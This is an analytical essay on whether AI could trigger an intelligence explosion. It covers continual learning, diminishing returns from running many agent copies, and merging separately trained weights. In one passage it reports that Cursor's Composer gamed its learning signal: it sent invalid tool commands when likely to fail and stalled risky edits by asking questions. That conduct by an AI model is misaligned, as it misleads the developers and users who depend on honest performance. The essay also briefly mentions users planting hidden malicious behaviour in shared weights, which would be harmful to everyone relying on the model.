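These calculations mostly begin once AI can do a researcher's whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when research still includes tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so a laboratory that automates most of them soon has to wait for people to finish the rest. Extra copies help with the automated tasks, but AI must also become more capable to reduce the share that only people can do. By design, the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. Aschenbrenner expected the last, hardest tasks to delay full automation by only a couple of years.

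In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For AI improvement to sustain its own acceleration, each point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure is rising.

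This doesn't contradict Forethought, whose 60% concerns a future laboratory with no human researchers. The threshold is also sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

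## The case for a rapid takeoff through AI systems that learn at work

Forethought has modelled an intelligence explosion that could happen entirely inside one company's data centres, before customers saw any of it. Patel expects the larger gains to come from outside the laboratory, once copies of a model work in thousands of workplaces, learn from the work as people do, and pool what they have learned. That requires continual learning, which very few released models can do.

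### Why Patel thinks notes are not enough

Patel (2025) set out the argument in a June essay, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. He had them tidy transcripts, pick out clips and write essays with him a passage at a time, and he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the models didn't improve from one session to the next. After he rewrote a few bad paragraphs, a model's suggestions for the next one became useful, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

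Patel argues that saving notes would not make up for an AI system's inability to learn at work, and gives the example of learning the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel says no student will play well at the first attempt, however many came before and however good the notes are, because the experience has to build up in one brain. He had seen a similar problem with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which compresses long sessions into summaries. It would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

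The saxophone example is a slightly unfair comparison, because the students are complete beginners, while a language model has already had an enormous amount of practice at reading, writing and programming. An experienced clarinettist with a page of advice might do quite well on the saxophone. So how well a model could learn a job from written notes depends a lot on how much of what people learn at work is skill that takes practice, and how much is facts and preferences that somebody could write down.

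Patel thinks much of it is skill. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn a white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

Patel argues that if copies in different jobs pooled their experience, one AI would be "learning how to do every single job in the world". A million copies that each worked for a year would together gain as much experience as 25,000 people do in forty-year careers, though much of it would be repetitive. Patel concludes that such a model might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithms again. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Unlike the explosion inside a laboratory, it doesn't require AI to be good at AI research.

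In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person simply picks these things up. He also passes on a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge for pooling what AI systems learn. Specialised agents would go out to work and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches through distillation.

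The macrophage example also points to a difficulty for pooling. If a copy learns something that is useful only in one laboratory, the other copies gain nothing from it. If the knowledge is useful everywhere, the developer could perhaps teach it once, before release. Patel's explosion depends on knowledge that a model can gain only at work but can also use in other workplaces. Some knowledge is surely like this, such as a feel for when a client is about to back out of a deal, but it's hard to say how much.

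### Consequences for AI companies

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel predicted that once models learn from use, the company with the best model would attract more users with harder work. Their feedback would improve the model further, so the company's lead would grow faster than it does now. A company would also lose more by holding a model back. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, a rival's somewhat worse model could have spent those four months learning from customers.

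Customers would also find it harder to leave. A programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. But once a model has spent months learning how a company works, switching suppliers would be like replacing an experienced employee with someone who needs training. Patel expects AI companies to charge for this. He also thinks they may subsidise customers who let the model learn from their sessions, and withhold their best models from those who don't.

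Safety testing would also have to change, because a test before release gives little information about a model that changes every day. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead. He also asks how a developer could stop users from planting hidden malicious behaviour in weights that everybody shares.

His August predictions partly conflict with his December essay, in which he expected no runaway leader. He expected continual learning to arrive in stages and other laboratories to copy each stage soon after, and he thought earlier advantages of this sort had done little to reduce competition. A rival may be able to copy a learning method within months, but it can't easily copy the experience that the leader's model has gathered with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), thought that catching up was already getting harder because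 the leading models increasingly help to build their successors, and he would not rule out a monopoly.

### The cost of separately updated weights

A company might want a model that learns its business and shares nothing with competitors. It would then need its own version of the weights, which is expensive to run. Patel takes his estimate of the cost from his interview with Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX. The study cards for the interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, contain the derivation:

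1. A cluster of chips works on many sequences (separate pieces of text in progress) as one batch. At each step it adds one token to every sequence.
2. The chips must load the model's weights from memory at each step. If there are W weights and the chips load M of them per second, this takes W/M seconds, whether the batch contains one sequence or thousands.
3. They must also do the arithmetic for each sequence. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. If A weights are active, the batch has B sequences and the chips do C multiplications per second, the arithmetic takes B × A/C seconds.
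4. Loading and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long the step takes. In a small batch, the arithmetic finishes early and the chips wait for memory. They are fully busy once B × A/C equals W/M, which gives B = (C/M) × (W/A).
5. C/M is about 300 on most current chips. For DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, Pope puts W/A at 8. The batch should therefore have at least 300 × 8 = 2,400 sequences.

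This may be somewhat low. Pope also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that DeepSeek V3 has about 37 billion active weights out of 700 billion, which would make W/A about 19 and the batch about 5,700. He added that operators usually choose a somewhat larger batch than the formula gives, because real hardware runs slower than its theoretical speed.

Below the ideal batch size, the cost per token rises roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the batch. If the ideal is 2,400 sequences, a company that kept 240 agents writing at once on its own weights would pay about ten times the minimum price per token. A single user would pay 2,400 times the minimum by this formula. But one sequence needs only the active eighth of the weights, so if the chips load nothing else, the multiple is about 300. Patel's figure is 100 or more, and Pope mentions a factor of a thousand. The calculation also leaves out each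 sequence's stored context, which the chips have to load separately for every user. Long contexts raise the cost for everyone, which reduces the lone user's relative disadvantage.

Few organisations could fill such a batch. Pope calculates that 2,000 sequences, at about 64 steps per second, produce 128,000 tokens per second, or about 11 billion a day.

One of two ways around the problem is a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model. The main weights can then serve all customers at once, and only the adapter differs between them. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an adapter takes about as much memory as a short phone video, but it suits small adjustments better than large new skills. Patel's estimate applies only if a company teaches its model more than an adapter can handle.

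The other way is to combine everybody's experience in one shared set of weights, which costs no more to run than a model today. The economics therefore favour the pooling that Patel's explosion requires. Customers would still have to agree to share what the model learned from them, and developers would need a way to merge the changes. Patel concedes that merging may be harder than updating one customer's weights, but expects somebody to solve the problem.

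### Why learning from the world could be slow

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees with Patel that AI systems will have to learn most jobs by doing them, and uses this to argue against a sudden takeoff. Reed expects that automated researchers confined to a data centre would get better at AI research without learning to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. Models become good at what they can practise, and for most work they have nothing to practise on. Programmers' actual work is online as code, but negotiators and executives have mostly left descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

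Simulations wouldn't necessarily help, because the researchers would need to know whether success in the simulation meant success outside it. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek for a more speculative argument. Some information, such as whether people will buy a new product, doesn't exist until people choose, so even a perfect simulator couldn't supply it.

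One reply is that the automated researchers could first invent an excellent method of continual learning, then learn everything else very quickly once they left the data centre. Reed doubts that they could tell good methods from bad ones without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

If Reed is right, takeoff has to wait for events that extra copies can't speed up. A thousand copies working as video editors for a year would gain a thousand years of experience, but none would have seen how an audience changes over five years. They would also need a thousand employers willing to hire them and share the results. One reader commenting on Patel's December essay argued that AI systems might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill and still learn it sooner, because tens of thousands of copies could collect the data at once. The same reader admitted that this wouldn't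 teach them to win a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. This distinction seems right. Pooled learning could be very fast for sales calls, which are numerous and end within minutes, and much slower for drug development or running a company.

Reed says his claim about what data AI companies lack is partly a guess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about training in the laboratory. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that models generalise from the tasks they train on, and that the breadth of their knowledge alone could make them better than people at everything.

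### Whether models need to change their weights

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in 2025 that continual learning was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks language models already pick up subtle context quickly, but that nobody gives them enough of it. Everything he had published in his newsletter came to an estimated 500,000 tokens, which would have fit in an existing model's context, but he had never tried giving it to one. He expected models' context to be managed better in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

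Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, challenged the saxophone example. He argued that the notes could run to millions of tokens, the model could write tools for itself, and the teacher could send the same student back in the same state of mind as often as necessary. He was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He had simpler remedies for Patel's other complaints. A user could start each session with examples of the preferred style, and record the reason for an improvement in a code comment.

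These remedies would probably fix much of what annoyed Patel. They also help his argument, because a program that plays the saxophone preserves the skill, and a company can copy it to every other robot at once without merging any weights. If notes and programs are enough, pooling becomes easier and could begin sooner. The limit would be how much each copy could find and use at the right moment.

Amodei's evidence comes from programming. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code is a written memory. Amodei answered that, by reading the code, the model learns what takes a new employee six months to learn. Both could be right, and they disagree about how many other jobs have, or could have, such a complete written record. Amodei describes learning from context as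 a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job, but he thinks it is enough to get AI most of the way to its largest effects.

He nevertheless saw a "good chance" in February 2026 that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. Transformer reported that his colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In a reply to Patel's June essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that it would be solved by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programmers to speed up the research. Patel finds it implausible that AI systems doing research without a child's ability to learn could discover how to produce that ability. But human researchers have made progress on many abilities they didn't understand at the start, and faster experiments would help them too.

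Even a solution might not bring a sudden jump. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that learning from few examples could take a lot of computing power. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations and that coming training runs would use 10²⁷, enough for some 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much as a person from the same experience with the same amount of computation, existing hardware would be enough for vastly superhuman AI. If it needed a thousand times as much computation, the same training run would cover only about three lifetimes.

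Patel himself gives one of the better reasons to expect less, which is that additional copies bring diminishing returns. He wrote in December 2025 that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspects that the benefit follows a power law in the number of copies. If the exponent were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, a million copies would together learn about eight times as much as a thousand. Returns would diminish less if the copies did different work, since a million copies could be spread across a thousand occupations, with a thousand in each.

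### What released systems do in late 2026

Most well-known chatbots still rely on notes to remember things between chats. Transformer explained in January 2026 that Claude stores information from its chats in a separate database, which it can consult like an attached file, while its weights stay frozen. ChatGPT's memory feature also carries information from one chat to another. As late as October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed. Douglas's prediction therefore looks too early, while Amodei's still has more than a year left.

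Developers freeze the weights partly because of catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so new training can overwrite earlier learning. Mixing old material into the new training data reduces the damage, but each update then requires more computation. Google's researchers have tried other approaches. Titans adds a small memory network that changes its weights during use while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, and the sleep framework adds a separate phase for absorbing new knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably only making the model "forget a little bit less". But Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's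 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning.

The clearest exception among released products is Composer, a programming model made by the software company Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all of the model's weights, checks the new version against a set of tests and releases it. Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-completion model. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

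This is a working version of pooled learning, since every user gets a model that has learned from all the others. The reported gains are modest, though, and Cursor needs a very large number of sessions for each update because the signal from users is noisy, whereas Patel's human editors can learn from a single remark. Composer also doesn't learn the habits of a particular company, although Cursor is exploring this.

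Learning from users also created new problems. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid commands when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the rewards before the behavior became widespread.

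## The case that extra copies soon stop helping

Both routes to a rapid takeoff work only if a million copies would achieve much more than a thousand. Sceptics accept that developers can make that many copies but doubt that the later ones add much.

### Naam on speed and ability

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, made this case in October 2026 in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that agents working in parallel finish many problems sooner, but he distinguishes this speed from intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He argues that the gains in intelligence from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

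Naam finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He expects AI to need conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain its own improvement. Parallel agents can help search through a training method's possible settings, but he thinks they are much less useful for inventing a new method.

He illustrates the argument with two charts that compare results from real teams of agents with the assumptions in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. The first chart goes up to 100 agents. The second extends the curves to a billion and scales each one so that its gain from the first ten agents equals one. The gains based on real teams are far below the assumed gains at 100 agents, and orders of magnitude below them at a billion.

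The size of the second gap depends on the shape of the curves. Here are three invented ones, each of which gains one unit between one agent and ten:

| Shape of the curve | Gain with 100 agents | Gain with a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with an exponent of 0.6 | 5 | about 84,000 |
| Equal gain from every tenfold increase | 2 | 9 |
| Levels off soon after ten agents | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The exponent in the first row is Forethought's median for λ. At 100 agents, the largest gain is less than five times the smallest, so a careful experiment might tell the curves apart, but noisy data might not. At a billion agents, the predicted gain depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Nobody has run a billion agents on one problem, so Naam's second chart is only as reliable as the curve he extends.

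Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that returns could improve if agents became much better at dividing problems among themselves, though the structure of machine-learning problems may prevent it. He also makes predictions about what he calls a natural experiment, using data that Anthropic had just released. The economics blogger Noah Smith summarised the debate a month later in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He mentions Naam's argument about swarms but gives no result for the natural experiment.

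### Work that has to happen in order

The best-known limit on parallel work comes from computer design. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, an essay by a programmer with 30 years' experience, traces it to 1967, when engineers hoped that a machine with 64 processors would run 64 times as fast as a machine with one. Gene Amdahl of IBM pointed out that every program contains some steps that must follow one another. If s is the share of the work that must happen in order and N is the number of workers, the job speeds up by a factor of

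1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of a job must be done in sequence, ten workers can finish it about 7 times as fast as one, 100 about 17 times as fast, and 10,000 19.96 times as fast. No number of workers can finish it 20 times as fast, because the sequential 5% still takes the same amount of time. The essay compares this to baking cookies, where friends can help shape the dough but the tray still needs ten minutes in the oven.

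In AI research, extra copies often have to wait for a training run to finish. Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, interviewed Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on agent teams. A single agent does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so Brown sees teams as a way to shorten the wait. According to a Chinese version of the interview by 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*, Brown said that some experiments must still run one after another, because researchers have to train a new model or see an earlier result first. He therefore doubts that automation would make progress 100 times as fast overnight. A second Chinese account, by 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己*, reports that Brown would consider a threefold speed-up enormous, and couldn't rule out either 50% or tenfold. If Amdahl's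 law were the only limit, a maximum speed-up of threefold would mean that a third of the work has to happen in order, and a maximum of tenfold would mean a tenth.

People could also be the bottleneck. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects companies to hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify. People would keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential. He welcomes this because it helps people stay in control. If that work took up even 5% of a project's time, the project could not go more than 20 times faster.

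However, Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. A laboratory with 10,000 researchers can also run hundreds of different projects at once, and the law doesn't limit how many of them succeed. The share of the work that must be done in order can also change, since faster copies and shorter training runs would both reduce it. The law counts most against a rapid takeoff if progress depends on a long series of large experiments, each designed in response to the last.

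Adding workers can even slow a job down. In the 1990s, engineers found that some database servers with 32 processors were slower than servers with eight, because the processors spent so much time keeping their copies of the data consistent. The computer scientist Neil Gunther extended Amdahl's law to cover this:

speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ is the share of the work that must happen in order, and κ measures how much the workers in each pair interfere with each other. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, so the last term eventually outweighs the others. The programmer estimates σ at 12% and κ at 3.2% for the coding agents in the essay. With those values, four agents work 2.29 times as fast as one, but eight work only 2.20 times as fast as one.

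That last figure is a prediction from the formula, and the programmer attributes all the interference to their own difficulty switching between agents. Copies that supervise one another would avoid that problem, though they would have to read one another's messages. A team of 10,000 contains about 50 million pairs, so it could work only if most pairs never dealt with each other directly. Large human organisations manage this with departments and managers, but lose some information as a result.

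### Many attempts at one problem

A sceptic also has to explain why a million attempts at a hard problem might achieve little more than one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

since (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them fail. With a success rate of 1%, a hundred attempts succeed 63% of the time. With a success rate of one in a billion, a million attempts succeed only 0.1% of the time. The second project uses 10,000 times as many attempts as the first and is still over 600 times less likely to succeed.

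This can produce the kind of curve that Naam describes. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that a copy solves once in 10 to 100 attempts, once in 100 to 1,000, and so on for each further power of ten. A team that makes N attempts solves most of the problems that a single attempt has more than a 1/N chance of solving. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds about the same number of solved problems, as in the middle row of the table above. If the copies share a blind spot that makes half the problems impossible for them, the curve levels off at 50%, as in the bottom row.

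Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. Software can check a formal proof with little computing power, so a million attempts at a proof may be worth making. But a million ideas for a better training method are less useful if testing each one requires an experiment on scarce processors.

The formula underestimates how much extra copies help when they can build on partial results. Suppose a proof needs five ideas, and a copy finds each idea in 1% of attempts. The chance that it finds all five in a single attempt is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if the copies can recognise each idea once one of them finds it, they need about 100 attempts per idea, or 500 in total. A single agent that kept good notes could do the same, so the team only adds speed. If each attempt took a day, the single agent would need more than a year, while a thousand copies would need about five days.

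How much extra copies help depends largely on whether partial progress in AI research is easy to detect. It often is, because a small change to a training recipe either lowers the model's error or doesn't. But an entirely new approach may look worse than the old one until most of its parts are in place, which fits Naam's view that swarms will be better at searching than at making breakthroughs.

### Chai's simulated research project

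Most research projects fall between a single sequence of steps and a set of independent attempts. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates one such project, a search for a better recipe for training a model, as a graph of steps. Each step can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. The first step is a baseline recipe, and each later step tries changing an earlier recipe or combining several.

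A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step takes one unit of time in the first layer and ten in the last. A new recipe's value is that of the best recipe it builds on, plus a random change. About five in six changes are improvements near the start, but only about one in three is in the deepest layer. Chai fitted parts of the simulation to records of two real searches, one for a language model and one for an image generator. In both, the best recipe lay more than 90% of the way down, so an agent had to work through a long chain of earlier steps to reach it.

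Chai's figures imply a limit much like Amdahl's. A chain of steps through all 17 layers takes about 94 units of time, and the whole graph contains roughly 3,000 units of work. So even an unlimited number of agents that lost no time to communication could finish the graph only about 30 times as fast as one agent. Many would be idle at the start, when almost every step depends on another that isn't finished.

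Chai measures progress by coverage, which is the share of steps the agents have finished, and by the value of the best recipe so far. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, all the agents work on one graph, and a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps it can do. This lets the team finish sooner but doesn't improve the best recipe in the graph.

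Agents could instead explore separately, with each effort producing its own graph. Chai makes some graphs more promising than others and scores them all on the same scale. The best recipe in a typical graph scores about 0.83, and about one graph in six contains a recipe that scores at least 0.95. By the formula for repeated attempts, four complete explorations would have a 52% chance of finding such a recipe, and sixteen would have a 95% chance. These settings appear to favour a shared project when time is short and separate projects when there is time to finish them.

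The simulation therefore shows how extra agents can improve the result as well as the speed, though with diminishing returns. It is less useful for judging whether a swarm could make a breakthrough. Chai gives the top tenth of graphs the same maximum score of 1, so an extraordinary discovery counts no more than a very good one. Chai also assumes how quickly improvements become rarer, but checked this assumption against the two real searches.

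### Replies

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of λ for swarms is less favourable to the sceptics than Naam's charts suggest. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports that Ord found four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance, so they could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. This puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7, with Forethought's median of 0.6 in the middle. Ord wrote that he had hoped for a lower value. With Forethought's other medians unchanged, the returns to software research (r) would be between 0.95 and 1.4, which is mostly above the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

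Ord and Naam could both be right about the data, because they are measuring different things. Suppose an agent gains five points on a test whenever it uses ten times as many tokens. With λ at 0.6, a million agents do as well as one agent with about 4,000 times as many tokens, so they gain only 18 points. One agent with a million times as many tokens would gain only 30, so the gain is small mostly because extra tokens add few points on this test, not because the work is divided. The growth model accounts for harder problems separately, through β, so Ord's λ is the more suitable number to put into it.

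This doesn't show that the growth model is right. The OpenAI measurements that Brown described to Patel stop at around 16 agents, and Brown said that nobody has good science on teams of 10,000. He also thinks the penalty depends heavily on the task. Agents can divide up a web search very easily and mathematics fairly easily, but he guesses that 10,000 of them wouldn't help much in writing a novel. AI research probably includes all three kinds of work.

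Speed may also matter more than Naam's distinction suggests. If today's models could already make most of the next year's discoveries, a swarm that made them in three months would speed up progress fourfold without solving any harder problems. Naam's argument is strongest if today's models could not make the next important discoveries, however long they worked.

The penalty for working in parallel could also shrink as models learn to cooperate. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would have to organise agents much as they organise a company, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he admits he was wrong, because AI can learn to organise work by itself. Clark likewise thinks better coordination could bring greater returns than Ord measured. But Petter Holme warns in his post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups can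 become stupider as well as smarter, and that the two effects might cancel out. He also thinks people should stop arguing from human society, since future AI systems may not resemble it. This objection weakens both Patel's use of Henrich's collective brains and any claim that swarms must suffer from human bureaucracy.

A better underlying model helps most, because it raises the success rate of every copy at once. If a new model raised the chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in a million, a million attempts would succeed 63% of the time instead of 0.1%. Brown takes a similar view of OpenAI's best-known swarm result, in which 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. 林 reports that Brown gives the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit and most of the rest to a very strong general model, though OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single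 agent.

This also limits what Naam's argument can show about a future takeoff. He is writing about copies of today's models, while Forethought's calculation begins with copies as good as the best human researchers. Naam acknowledges that Amodei's phrase for such a workforce, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", already assumes that each member is a genius. A sceptic about swarms could therefore still expect a rapid takeoff once individual models are good enough. Naam doesn't expect one, for separate reasons. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster research was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing so too.

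Smith, who published both essays on his blog, isn't sure how much the dispute matters. In his introduction to Naam's essay on swarms, he writes that the underlying models are still improving at an impressive rate, "swarm or no swarm". He had earlier predicted that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion. But people would have much less time to prepare if that progress took one or two years instead of a steady fourteen.

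## Whether what separate copies learn can be merged into one model

Extra copies would add more if each learned something different and a developer could then combine all of it in one model. Hinton and Patel both expect this, but by different methods. Hinton's copies average their gradients after every small step of training, which loses nothing, whereas Patel's would spend weeks or months in different jobs before being merged. Merging copies that have learned separately usually loses something, and the loss tends to grow with the number of copies and how far they have drifted apart.

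### Averaging gradients at every step

Suppose that n copies start with the same weights, w. Each reads a different stretch of text and computes its own gradient, and the copies exchange these gradients, g₁ to gₙ. Each copy then applies the average:

w_new = w + η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. (Textbooks usually define the gradient with the opposite sign and subtract it.) Suppose one weight is 0.500, two copies have gradients of +0.2 and +0.4 for it, and η is 0.1. Both copies add 0.1 times the average gradient, 0.3, and arrive at 0.530. The same happens for every other weight and at every later step, so the copies stay identical and are in effect one model learning on many machines.

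The drawback is network traffic, because at every step the copies must exchange a list with one number for each of the model's weights. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, assuming that each step takes 20 seconds. They found that the network would need to carry about 324 gigabits per second to keep the processors computing even half the time.

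### Synchronising every few hundred steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to communicate far less often. Their method works in rounds:

1. Several groups of machines, which may be in different data centres, start with the same weights.
2. Each group trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts the starting weights from its new weights, which gives the change it has made.
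4. The groups average these changes and apply the result to the starting weights. They also add some momentum, which means that they carry on partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
5. Every group takes the new weights and begins the next round.

This method would be the same as ordinary training if each round used one plain gradient step and no momentum. In the original experiments, training with eight groups worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, synchronising every 300 steps reduces the network speed needed to train DeepSeek-V3 from 324 gigabits per second to 1.7.

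But the copies drift apart during a round, and the average of their changes is then no longer quite the change that one model would have made. Charles and colleagues measured the effect on the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts new text, when the copies synchronised every 30 steps:

| Weights in the model | Copies | Loss compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 8 | 3.9% higher |
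| 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% higher |
| 10 billion | 4 | 0.3% higher |
| 10 billion | 2 | 0.2% lower |

The small gain in the last row probably comes from the momentum, since a single copy trained this way improved by the same amount. Percentage changes in loss are easier to interpret as changes in model size. In the same experiments, the loss under ordinary training was roughly proportional to model size to the power of −0.095, so a model about 11% smaller would have had a 1.1% higher loss.

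Merging works less well with many copies. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a model of 178 million weights with up to 128 copies. With 128 copies, the loss was 16.5% higher than with ordinary training. If the same conversion holds for their data, the merged model was only as good as an ordinary model a fifth of its size. They reduced the penalty to 9.7% with a different rule for combining the changes, which mainly stops a few strong directions from dominating the average. Using a larger model also helped somewhat. With 64 copies and the original rule, the penalty was 10.9% at 178 million weights and 8.7% at 512 million.

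Later versions relax the synchronisation schedule further. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the copies keep training while they synchronise. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also lets each group work at its own speed, while a central program combines the changes from whichever groups are ready. With eight groups, this matched ordinary training on models of up to nine billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. It performs about as well as centrally trained models of similar size.

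None of these copies trains separately for long. At 20 seconds a step, 30 steps take ten minutes and 300 take less than two hours. The copies are also trained toward the same goal, usually on shares of one large collection of text, whereas Patel's copies would have different jobs. Still, Douillard and colleagues report that their method works well when the groups have different kinds of data.

### Adding and averaging finished weights

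Horoi and colleagues point out that each round of DiLoCo is a small merge. Developers usually merge models only once, after training them separately for much longer than a DiLoCo round. These models are usually copies of one base model that have been trained further on different subjects.

The simplest method is to average the finished weights. Researchers named the result a "model soup" in 2022, when they averaged several versions of a model that had trained for the same task. Task arithmetic, from the same year, works with the changes instead. If d₁ is the first specialist's weights minus the base model's weights, and so on, then

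w_merged = w + s × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

where the developer chooses the scale, s. Setting s to 1/n gives the plain average, and setting it to 1 adds every change in full.

Imagine 100 copies that each learn an unrelated skill. Each moves the weights equally far, and all the changes are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, adding them moves the weights √100 = 10 times as far as any one copy moved them. The developer then has these options:

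| Scale (s) | Share of each change that remains | Distance from the base model, compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (average) | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 (sum) | 100% | 10 |

Averaging the changes from 100 specialists almost erases each skill. Adding them keeps every change in full but produces a combination of weights that no copy has had. Each specialist's change worked when the other weights were roughly where the base model had them, and the 99 other changes have now moved those weights too. For small movements, the damage typically grows with the square of the distance moved, so moving ten times as far does about a hundred times as much damage. This approximation fails for larger movements.

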